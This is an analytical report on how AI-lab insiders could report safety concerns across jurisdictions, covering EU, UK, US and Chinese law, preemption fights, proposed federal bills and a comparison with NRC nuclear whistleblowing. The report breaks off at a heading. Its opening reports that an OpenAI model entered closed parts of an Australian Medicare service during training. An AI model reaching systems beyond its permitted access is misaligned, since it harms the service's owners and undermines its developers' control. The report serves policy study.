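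## Reports about developers in other countries

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during the company's internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were accessed. An insider who wanted to prevent such an intrusion would have had to choose between warning officials in California, who had power over the company, and warning officials in Australia, whose systems were at risk.

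A single report can involve four different countries. Where the insider works mostly determines which employment law protects them. Where the company is based determines which officials can most easily demand its records and which courts can punish a refusal. Where the model was trained matters because the logs and weights may be stored there, although American courts can usually make a company produce records it controls abroad. Whether the AI Act applies depends largely on where the company offers the model.

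The table applies these facts to three insiders.

| Insider | Body that may receive the report | Protection for that report | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| London employee of a US developer | California attorney general | UK law, on strict conditions | Strong if the company is in California |
| California employee of a US developer | EU AI Office | None from the EU; possibly some through the SEC | Yes, if the company offers the model in the EU |
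| Engineer at a Chinese developer | EU AI Office | None, and a risk of prosecution in China | Yes in law, but hard to enforce |
| The same engineer | Chinese authorities | Confidentiality; little job protection | Strong |

### Foreign providers under the AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model reaches the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through an API, a cloud service or a download. This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

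A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties. It would know far less about the model than the developer's engineers do.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. Friedl (2025) points out that EU privacy law and medical device rules already require similar representatives. Slaughter and May, a British law firm, warns that the job goes beyond "simply acting as a mailbox". Under Article 54, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office what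 it needs to check compliance. The Office can send its questions to the representative instead of the provider.

The representative must also resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. A credible warning from an insider could therefore force it to alert the regulator. But the provider pays the representative, and Article 54 doesn't require the representative to keep an insider's name from the provider, so the AI Office's own whistleblower tool is safer for insiders. The representative is more useful to officials, because it gives them someone in Europe to question, although its files need not include test logs or managers' e-mails.

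### A London employee of an American developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London. Suppose an employee in one of these offices learns that the company's California headquarters is testing a dangerous model without proper monitoring.

British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, or a breach of a legal duty, if they reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 applies wherever the problem occurs and whichever country's law governs it, so a report about a breach of SB 53 in San Francisco can be protected.

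A report to the UK AI Security Institute, the California attorney general or the EU AI Office has to meet a stricter test, because the first was not on the official list of bodies in 2025 and the other two are foreign. The employee must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have told the employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The choice of recipient must also be reasonable. Two employees who had e-mailed their executives and had their concerns dismissed, as happened at OpenAI, would already have met part of this test. The law drops the requirement to tell the employer first if the danger is exceptionally serious.

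The attorney general is probably the best recipient, because his office can subpoena a company based in California and sue it there. SB 53 may not protect the employee, since American courts generally presume that a state's employment laws do not govern work done abroad. Reporting to the SEC would not solve the lack of protection, because in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014) a federal appeals court held that the main law protecting SEC whistleblowers from retaliation did not cover a man who had worked for Siemens in China. People outside the United States can still earn the SEC's rewards, and received about a fifth of them in 2021, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

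The London employee could also use the EU's tool, but a British contract gives no protection under the EU directive, so the employee's protection would again depend on the stricter British test.

### A California employee who writes to the EU AI Office

The Commission's description of the tool does not restrict its use by nationality or residence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests that a Californian might choose the tool for its confidentiality, its staff's knowledge of AI and the Office's enforcement powers. The Office can question and fine the large American developers because they sell their models in Europe.

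Neither EU law nor SB 53 protects this report. The European Commission is not on SB 53's list of recipients. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers breaches of American federal, state and local law, so a breach of the AI Act is not enough on its own. The same facts might also show a breach of SB 53, but a court would still have to decide whether a foreign regulator counts as a government agency under section 1102.5.

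An insider could write to both California and Brussels. SB 53 or section 1102.5 might then protect the employee for the letter to California, but the company could say that it dismissed them for the letter to Brussels. If the information suggests that the company misled its investors, the insider may also qualify for protection by reporting separately to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that this protection starts only once the employee has reported to the SEC, so the letter to the SEC should go first.

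Sending documents to EU officials is riskier for an insider than sending them to California officials, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not protect disclosures to foreign officials. It would again be safer to describe a test and name the file than to send the file itself.

### An engineer at a Chinese developer

European companies increasingly run Chinese models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. These companies can often download the models' weights and run them on their own computers.

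An engineer at the Chinese developer can use the EU's tool, and the Commission interprets the act as covering a model once it is downloaded. But if the licence is genuinely open and the weights are public, the provider does not have to appoint a representative or give the Office technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply if the model poses a systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

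DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how much depends on this threshold. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, from a Washington think tank, expected its status to be one of the AI Office's first important decisions. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

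6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, and the further training that produced R1 probably didn't close the gap. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek also has until August 2027 to bring R1 into compliance, because that is the deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

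A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. If the company plans to offer a newer and larger model in Europe and has not sent this notice, the engineer could simply report that. The Office can then check its own files for the notice without seeing any logs.

Making the company obey is harder. A Chinese developer with no office or assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce it. By August, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but none was a Chinese model developer, Huxiu reports. The article suggests that signing could conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced weights abroad. A company that earns money in Europe, for example through cloud services, has more to lose by refusing to answer the AI Office.

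### What Chinese law offers the engineer

Chinese authorities have far more power over the company, and Chinese law gives the engineer several ways to report to them. Under the Cybersecurity Law, anyone may report conduct that endangers network security to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the telecoms authorities or the police. The department that receives the report must deal with it promptly or pass it to the department responsible, and must keep the reporter's details confidential. As written, this is a clearer duty to act than SB 53 places on California's attorney general. The Cyberspace Administration also runs a hotline, 12377, but it deals mainly with illegal and harmful content online.

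China's main rules on chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, let users report services that break the law. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models used only internally or offered only abroad. The AI Act has a similar gap.

Protection against dismissal is less complete. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major hidden risks. That was an instruction to officials, so a dismissed engineer could not enforce it in court. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems at work, but its drafters had mines and factories in mind, and it is doubtful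 that a dangerous test result would count as one.

The police response to Li Wenliang is a reason for caution about giving warnings outside official channels. At the end of December 2019, Li, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private chat group about a new SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours and withdrew the reprimand only after his death.

A report to Brussels could be a crime. Four sets of rules bear on it:

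- Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The AI Office can impose fines, so Chinese officials could well treat it as one.
- Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally supply state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations. The usual sentence is five to ten years, and the most serious cases can bring life imprisonment. The Supreme People's Court has defined intelligence to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests.
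- Article 219-1 of the same law, added in 2021, makes it a crime to illegally supply trade secrets to a foreign organisation, with up to five years in prison and more in serious cases.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, widened in 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security, whether or not anyone has classified them.

An unpublished result showing that a model can break into power stations might fall under all four. The EU's anonymous inbox reduces the risk to the engineer but cannot remove it, because the Office would probably have to ask the company about the result. It is safer for the engineer to report to the Chinese authorities, but they may judge the model's danger differently from European officials and have no duty to inform them.

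### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice acted against a foreign chatbot within days. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Article 58 lets an authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost immediately. On 11 April the Garante listed what the company had to change, and the service returned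 on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

The Garante acted faster still on DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

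Both orders came quickly largely because neither required proof that the model was dangerous. An insider could prompt a similar order by showing that a company misuses personal data, but not by showing that its model can help someone make a virus. National authorities have less freedom to act alone against companies with a European base. OpenAI had no such base in 2023, so Italy could act alone. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's authority now normally leads, though other national authorities can adopt urgent measures for up to three months.

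The Garante's order against DeepSeek also left the model itself in circulation. DeepSeek had published R1's weights on 20 January, ten days before the order, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them. An Italian company could run its own copy without sending any data to China, and the order did not restrict that use. Removing an app from a store stops new users from downloading it, but copies of the weights that people have already downloaded keep working. Regulators therefore need to receive and act on a report about such a model before the developer publishes its weights.

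### Passing a warning between governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they signed no formal AI agreement at the summit. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reports that, as of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert.

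Insiders cannot write to this channel directly. A warning from a Chinese engineer would reach Washington only if Beijing believed it and chose to reveal a weakness in a Chinese model to its main rival. An American engineer's warning would depend on Washington in the same way. The channel is also meant for incidents, so it may not carry warnings about something that has not yet gone wrong.

Government testing institutes have looser arrangements. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, including by sharing information about models' risks and monitoring safety incidents. This led to an international network of safety institutes, which does not include China. The Seoul statement is not binding, and it did not create a way for insiders to submit reports. If a developer's employee told the UK institute about a danger, the institute could tell its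 American counterpart, subject to its agreement with the developer, but neither institute could order the company to act.

Enforcement agencies have firmer legal routes, though lawmakers did not design them for AI. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the Federal Trade Commission share confidential files with foreign agencies that pursue similar consumer protection cases, and gather evidence for them. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. California's SB 53 lists the bodies to which the attorney general may pass a covered employee's report, and foreign governments are not among them. A warning to the attorney general about a model due for release in Europe might therefore not reach European regulators.

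Some governments want a new international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, Finland and Norway lead the proposal, 20 other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, while the United States opposes international regulation. Such a body could give insiders one place to report any developer. Its members would have to decide whether it may accept a report that the insider's government has forbidden.

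## Federal deregulation and preemption of state AI law

The federal government can stop a state from acting on a report, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. This is called preemption. Bonta's powers over OpenAI come from California law, so preemption could remove some of them.

A state can lose its power over AI developers in three ways. Congress can pass a law forbidding states to regulate them. A court can rule that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. The federal government can also pressure a state to weaken its law by suing it or withholding money. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, because an executive order only instructs federal officials.

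A preempted law stays on the books, but the state cannot enforce it. If the federal law later expires, the state can usually enforce its law again.

### The 2025 moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer groups and some Republicans objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill in December without it.

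President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to contest state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband programme money left over once they have paid for their networks. A state that lost this money could argue in court that only Congress may attach such a condition.

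The order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Opponents of SB 53 could argue that its safety reporting requirement fits that description. But the task force still has to win in court. One argument the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

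On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the plan as preempting state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. If Congress followed it, the states would lose powers that no new agency would take over.

On 1 July, the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement about the accuracy of AI. According to the draft, as Broadband Breakfast reports, federal regulation already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress never said so explicitly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind the courts, and this one applies poorly to SB 53, because that law does not regulate a model's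 answers to users.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before any court had ruled on it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had both sued over the act. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices and, according to EPIC, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original and legislators had already postponed it.

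Broadband Breakfast's 29 November overview describes the suits over Colorado's law and mentions none against SB 53. But a developer could wait until the attorney general tried to enforce SB 53 and then raise the same arguments in its defence. That would add months to a case already too slow to stop a release.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI has asked a federal court to block another California law, using some of the constitutional arguments that could limit SB 53. That law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026) explains the company's claims in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

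xAI argues that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. Much depends on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, before the law existed, and that helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries so general that they appear to reveal very little. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI would have to show why its own summary must reveal more.

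SB 53 is less exposed to this claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the state's public reports.

xAI also argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Under a Supreme Court case called *Zauderer*, governments may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". xAI wants the courts to confine that rule to advertising that might deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a sale. If they agreed, the duty to publish safety frameworks under SB 53 would be in doubt, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures. Sokhansanj thought in January 2026 that xAI's claims faced significant hurdles.

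SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a First Amendment challenge. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts such as the size of a training dataset, whereas SB 53 requires them to disclose assessments of catastrophic risk, which are partly judgements about a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report on how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could compare its risk assessments to those reports. California could answer that SB 53 regulates how developers handle a dangerous product and does not require them to give views on political speech.

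Even if courts fully accepted this argument, most of the whistleblower rules would remain in force. A ban on firing a covered employee does not compel the company to say anything, and courts can strike down one part of a law and keep the rest. But employees would have less to report, because they could not report a company for breaking a framework it had no duty to publish.

### The White House accord

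On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

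- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room for "laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

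The first layer covers training, so it applies to internal models that the EU's AI Act may not cover. But the accord offers insiders little, because none of its four layers gives them a public official to report to or protects them if they report. The board committee might have given the two OpenAI employees someone to write to above the executives who dismissed their warnings, and an insider could possibly also turn to an external evaluator. But Koch and his co-authors point out that two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, including a contact for an outside evaluator.

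A regulator might get slightly more from the accord. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its controls, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the statement as deceptive. They would have a harder time punishing a company for not appointing an auditor, because the accord says only what companies "should" do.

### Federal bills after the Anthropic warnings

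Three weeks before the accord, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for action. Their ideas ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, but congressional leaders showed little urgency. Coxon's post was about the whole industry and did not identify a test, a model or a broken rule, so an enforcement agency would have had little to investigate.

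The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the warnings brought Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the deployment of a model that creates a catastrophic risk. This would be a striking change for Cruz, who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Thune, as majority leader, could bring such a bill to a vote. But the article gives no bill number, and Solender's survey of proposals, published a day earlier, does not include the bill. The article also does not name the regulator, and an insider would still need to know which office to write to. A power to block deployment would not cover a model kept for internal research.

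Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the much more detailed FRONTIER Act in July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents. The largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. An under secretary of commerce would evaluate the incident reports, which state attorneys general could also choose to receive.

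The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order and says wilful violations would be crimes. OpenAI took in about $74 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so the maximum penalty for a single violation would cost it roughly 14% of its daily revenue for each day the violation continued.

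This power would fit the case of the engineer who saw a model give expert help with a virus three weeks before the model's release. The secretary could act without first persuading a judge, and because the order could restrict development, it could also cover a research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The two OpenAI employees would have had more trouble getting an order, since poor monitoring is not obviously an *imminent* catastrophe. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on those grounds, so if the secretary refused to act, the FTC could not do it instead.

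A proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn provides more clearly for reports from insiders. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to create a way for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously, according to a summary from her office. The section that creates this channel does not include a power to halt a model.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants companies to also report incidents that occur during internal training and testing. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, adds that companies should be required to preserve the logs, which they might otherwise delete before officials ask for them.

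Congress has not moved quickly on AI legislation. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The last step that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists for the FRONTIER Act is its referral to two committees on 23 July. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

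### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a single national rule want to spare developers from having to follow different state laws. From January 2027, California and New York will set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and Illinois has passed its own frontier safety bill. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

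A national system could also help insiders, who would not have to guess which "federal authority" SB 53 refers to. A federal office could also afford experts that a state may struggle to hire. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre, which now gets $15 million. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says CAISI could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

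The states can reply that Congress keeps proposing national rules without passing them, and that state laws differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests because New York modelled its final law on California's. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, while Trump was still praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing" at the end of September.

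Having two offices also protects against one failing to act. In the invented example at the start, a report had an 11% chance of leading to an order. If two offices each had that chance and decided independently, the chance of at least one order would be 1 − 0.89², or about 21%. A single national office would have to be almost twice as effective as either of them to match that. Better funding might make it that effective, but an administration that opposed regulation could also leave it idle.

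Under the "floor preemption" compromise that Trahan set out on 19 November, state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand, and weaker ones would be preempted. Parts of federal environmental and employment law already work this way. But state and federal laws could be hard to compare. If federal law required reports within three days but only when someone had died, while California allowed 15 days but covered more kinds of incident, a court would have to decide which law was more protective, or whether to compare them clause by clause.

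### What would remain of SB 53

The executive order, the FTC's draft statement and the White House accord all leave SB 53 in force. The bills would not.

The Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois measures. A Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax notes that the draft does not distinguish federalizing these measures from preempting them. The office also said that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reporting and whistleblower protections among those standards, so California might lose its own rules but still do much of the enforcement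 work.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave general laws, including consumer protection laws, in place. The word "new" could cause a dispute. If it refers only to obligations that states adopt after the federal act, the act would not preempt any of SB 53. If it also covers duties that did not exist before states began to regulate frontier AI, the act would preempt most of SB 53's duties on companies. The table assumes the second reading.

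| Part of SB 53 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | FRONTIER Act with a floor (November) | Blackburn's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and safety reports | Blocked for three years; federal duties instead | Probably lost | Kept where stricter than federal law | Lost |
| Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Blocked for three years; federal duties instead | Probably lost | Kept where stricter than federal law | Probably lost |
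| Protection of covered employees | Probably replaced by federal protection | Probably kept | Probably kept | Unclear |
| Attorney general's yearly summary of reports | Probably kept | Probably kept | Probably kept | Probably kept |

The summary requirement in the last row survives because it applies to the state, and these bills restrict what states can demand of developers. The attorney general could still read insiders' letters but would lose the power to enforce the rules they describe. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive the FRONTIER Act too, because the suit relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

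The engineer in San Francisco, who may not be a covered employee, would depend on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of federal as well as state law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that ignored its own framework would be breaking federal law, so section 1102.5 would still protect her if she reported it to a government agency. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked California's requirement that developers follow their frameworks without creating a federal one. A company could then have ignored its framework without breaking any AI safety law, and section 1102.5 would not have protected her for reporting it on that ground.

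## Nuclear safety allegations and the Millstone shutdown

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government a power over AI models that it already has over nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors, takes safety warnings from the people who work in them, and can order a reactor to shut down. Even so, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut spent more than three years in the 1990s trying to get one violation corrected, and NRC staff had known about it for years.

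### How the NRC handles an allegation

The NRC calls a warning of this kind an allegation, meaning an unproven claim that something is improper or inadequate in an activity it regulates. Under its internal directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), any NRC employee can receive an allegation, including an anonymous one, and staff may also pick one up from a newspaper or social media. The directive sets no threshold for accepting a concern, and the concern need not involve a broken rule. If the San Francisco engineer, who saw a dangerous test result but no violation, had worked at a reactor, the NRC would have accepted her concern.

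| Stage | What NRC staff do | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Write the allegation down and send it to a coordinator | 5 days |
| Review board | Judge how serious it is and assign the work | 30 days |
| Acknowledgement | Send the reporter a letter restating the concerns | 30 days |
| Second review | Bring the board back if the case is still open | 6 months, then about every 4 months |
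| Progress letter | Tell the reporter where the case stands | Every 180 days |
| Closure | Send the reporter the facts and a conclusion on each concern | None in the directive |

The NRC aims to resolve allegations within 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. If an allegation suggests an immediate or significant threat to the public, managers can act before the board meets.

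The board includes at least a senior manager, the coordinator and someone from the office that will do the work. If the allegation suggests a deliberate violation, an investigator and a lawyer should attend too. Staff with technical responsibility for the subject therefore help decide what to pursue, whereas at the SEC lawyers do the first sorting of tips.

The board can send inspectors, order a technical review or ask the company to investigate itself. The directive favours asking the company "whenever possible and appropriate", because the company can reach the people, equipment and documents fastest. NRC staff must then verify part of the answer, for example by checking that a document the company cites exists. Unless the danger is urgent, they generally do not ask the company to investigate if the request would expose the reporter or compromise an investigation, or if the allegation concerns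 the senior managers who would receive the request. The two OpenAI employees complained about decisions by top executives, so an agency with these rules would normally have looked into their complaint itself.

POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, objected in 2009 to an earlier version of the policy, which told staff to refer as many allegations as possible to the company. POGO wanted as few referrals as possible. The current directive gives the board more reasons not to refer a case, but asking the company is still the preferred course.

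Inspectors who check an allegation normally do not know who made it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The inspectors' published reports do not reveal that an issue began as an allegation. The NRC can still name the reporter in some circumstances, such as an urgent danger, a court order or an investigation of deliberate wrongdoing.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, about five a week, and 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Most contained one to three concerns. Staff substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors over five years, and 18% in 2024. The NRC can close a concern because it has too little information to decide, so some of the unsubstantiated concerns may be true. Some of those it substantiated may be minor.

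Retaliation complaints, the largest category, take longer. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of those it received in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. An investigation can take up to a year.

A sharp rise in allegations can itself be a warning. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists four allegations in 2023 and 21 in 2024 for the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, and the NRC confirmed that workers in the plant's operations department felt discouraged from raising concerns. An AI agency could watch for a similar rise in reports about one developer.

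### The powers behind the process

A company has a strong reason to answer the NRC's questions, because it cannot run a commercial reactor without an NRC licence. The licence is based on a technical description of the plant, the final safety analysis report, which states, for example, how much heat each cooling system can remove. In the 1990s, an owner needed the NRC's approval before departing from this description in a way that raised a new safety question.

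The NRC also has resident inspectors who work full time at each operating plant. NRC managers tell them about open allegations at their plant, without saying who made them, so the inspectors can watch for relevant facts on their ordinary rounds.

The NRC responds to violations mainly with formal notices and fines. It took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025, including cases that did not begin with an allegation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). It can also suspend or revoke a licence, and its orders can take effect immediately. In March 1987, for example, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

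The NRC rarely needs to order a shutdown. NucNet reports that in the agency's ratings for 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and none was in the lowest, which requires a shutdown.

### George Galatis and the fuel pool

In the early 1990s, Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. Every year or two, a reactor's operators replace some of its fuel. The used fuel still gives off heat, so they keep it in a deep pool of water with its own cooling system. The safety report for Millstone 1 assumed that a normal refuelling would put about a third of the reactor's fuel in the pool, but the plant's staff moved all of the reactor's fuel there each time.

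George Galatis, an engineer who had worked for the company for almost ten years, noticed the problem in March 1992 while ordering a part for the pool's cooling system. He needed to know how much heat the system had to remove. Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, a cover story that draws heavily on Galatis's account, reports that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that the company had analysed for 8 million. Galatis feared that if the main cooling system failed while all the fuel was in the pool, the backups might not cope and the water could boil.

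In June 1992 Galatis wrote in a memo that the pool violated the plant's licence. The company did not act on the memo for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice and a colleague who specialised in used fuel supported him in writing. Time reports that his supervisors denied for 18 months that there was a problem. The company hired outside consultants to prove him wrong, but they agreed with him.

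Galatis then went to the NRC. According to Time, four months passed before an investigator contacted him, and the investigator discussed his charges with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called inadvertent. In June 1995 an NRC official came to Millstone to discuss the fuel pool with the company's licensing staff but would not meet Galatis. The colleague who had supported him gave evidence to an NRC inspector on 10 July. The colleague said that less than a week later a human-resources officer told him he was not a team player and went through the company's dismissal policies. The officer called his account slanted.

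Other employees had reason to keep quiet. Time reported that two dozen people at Millstone had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and that the NRC had fined the company in two of those cases.

### What NRC staff already knew

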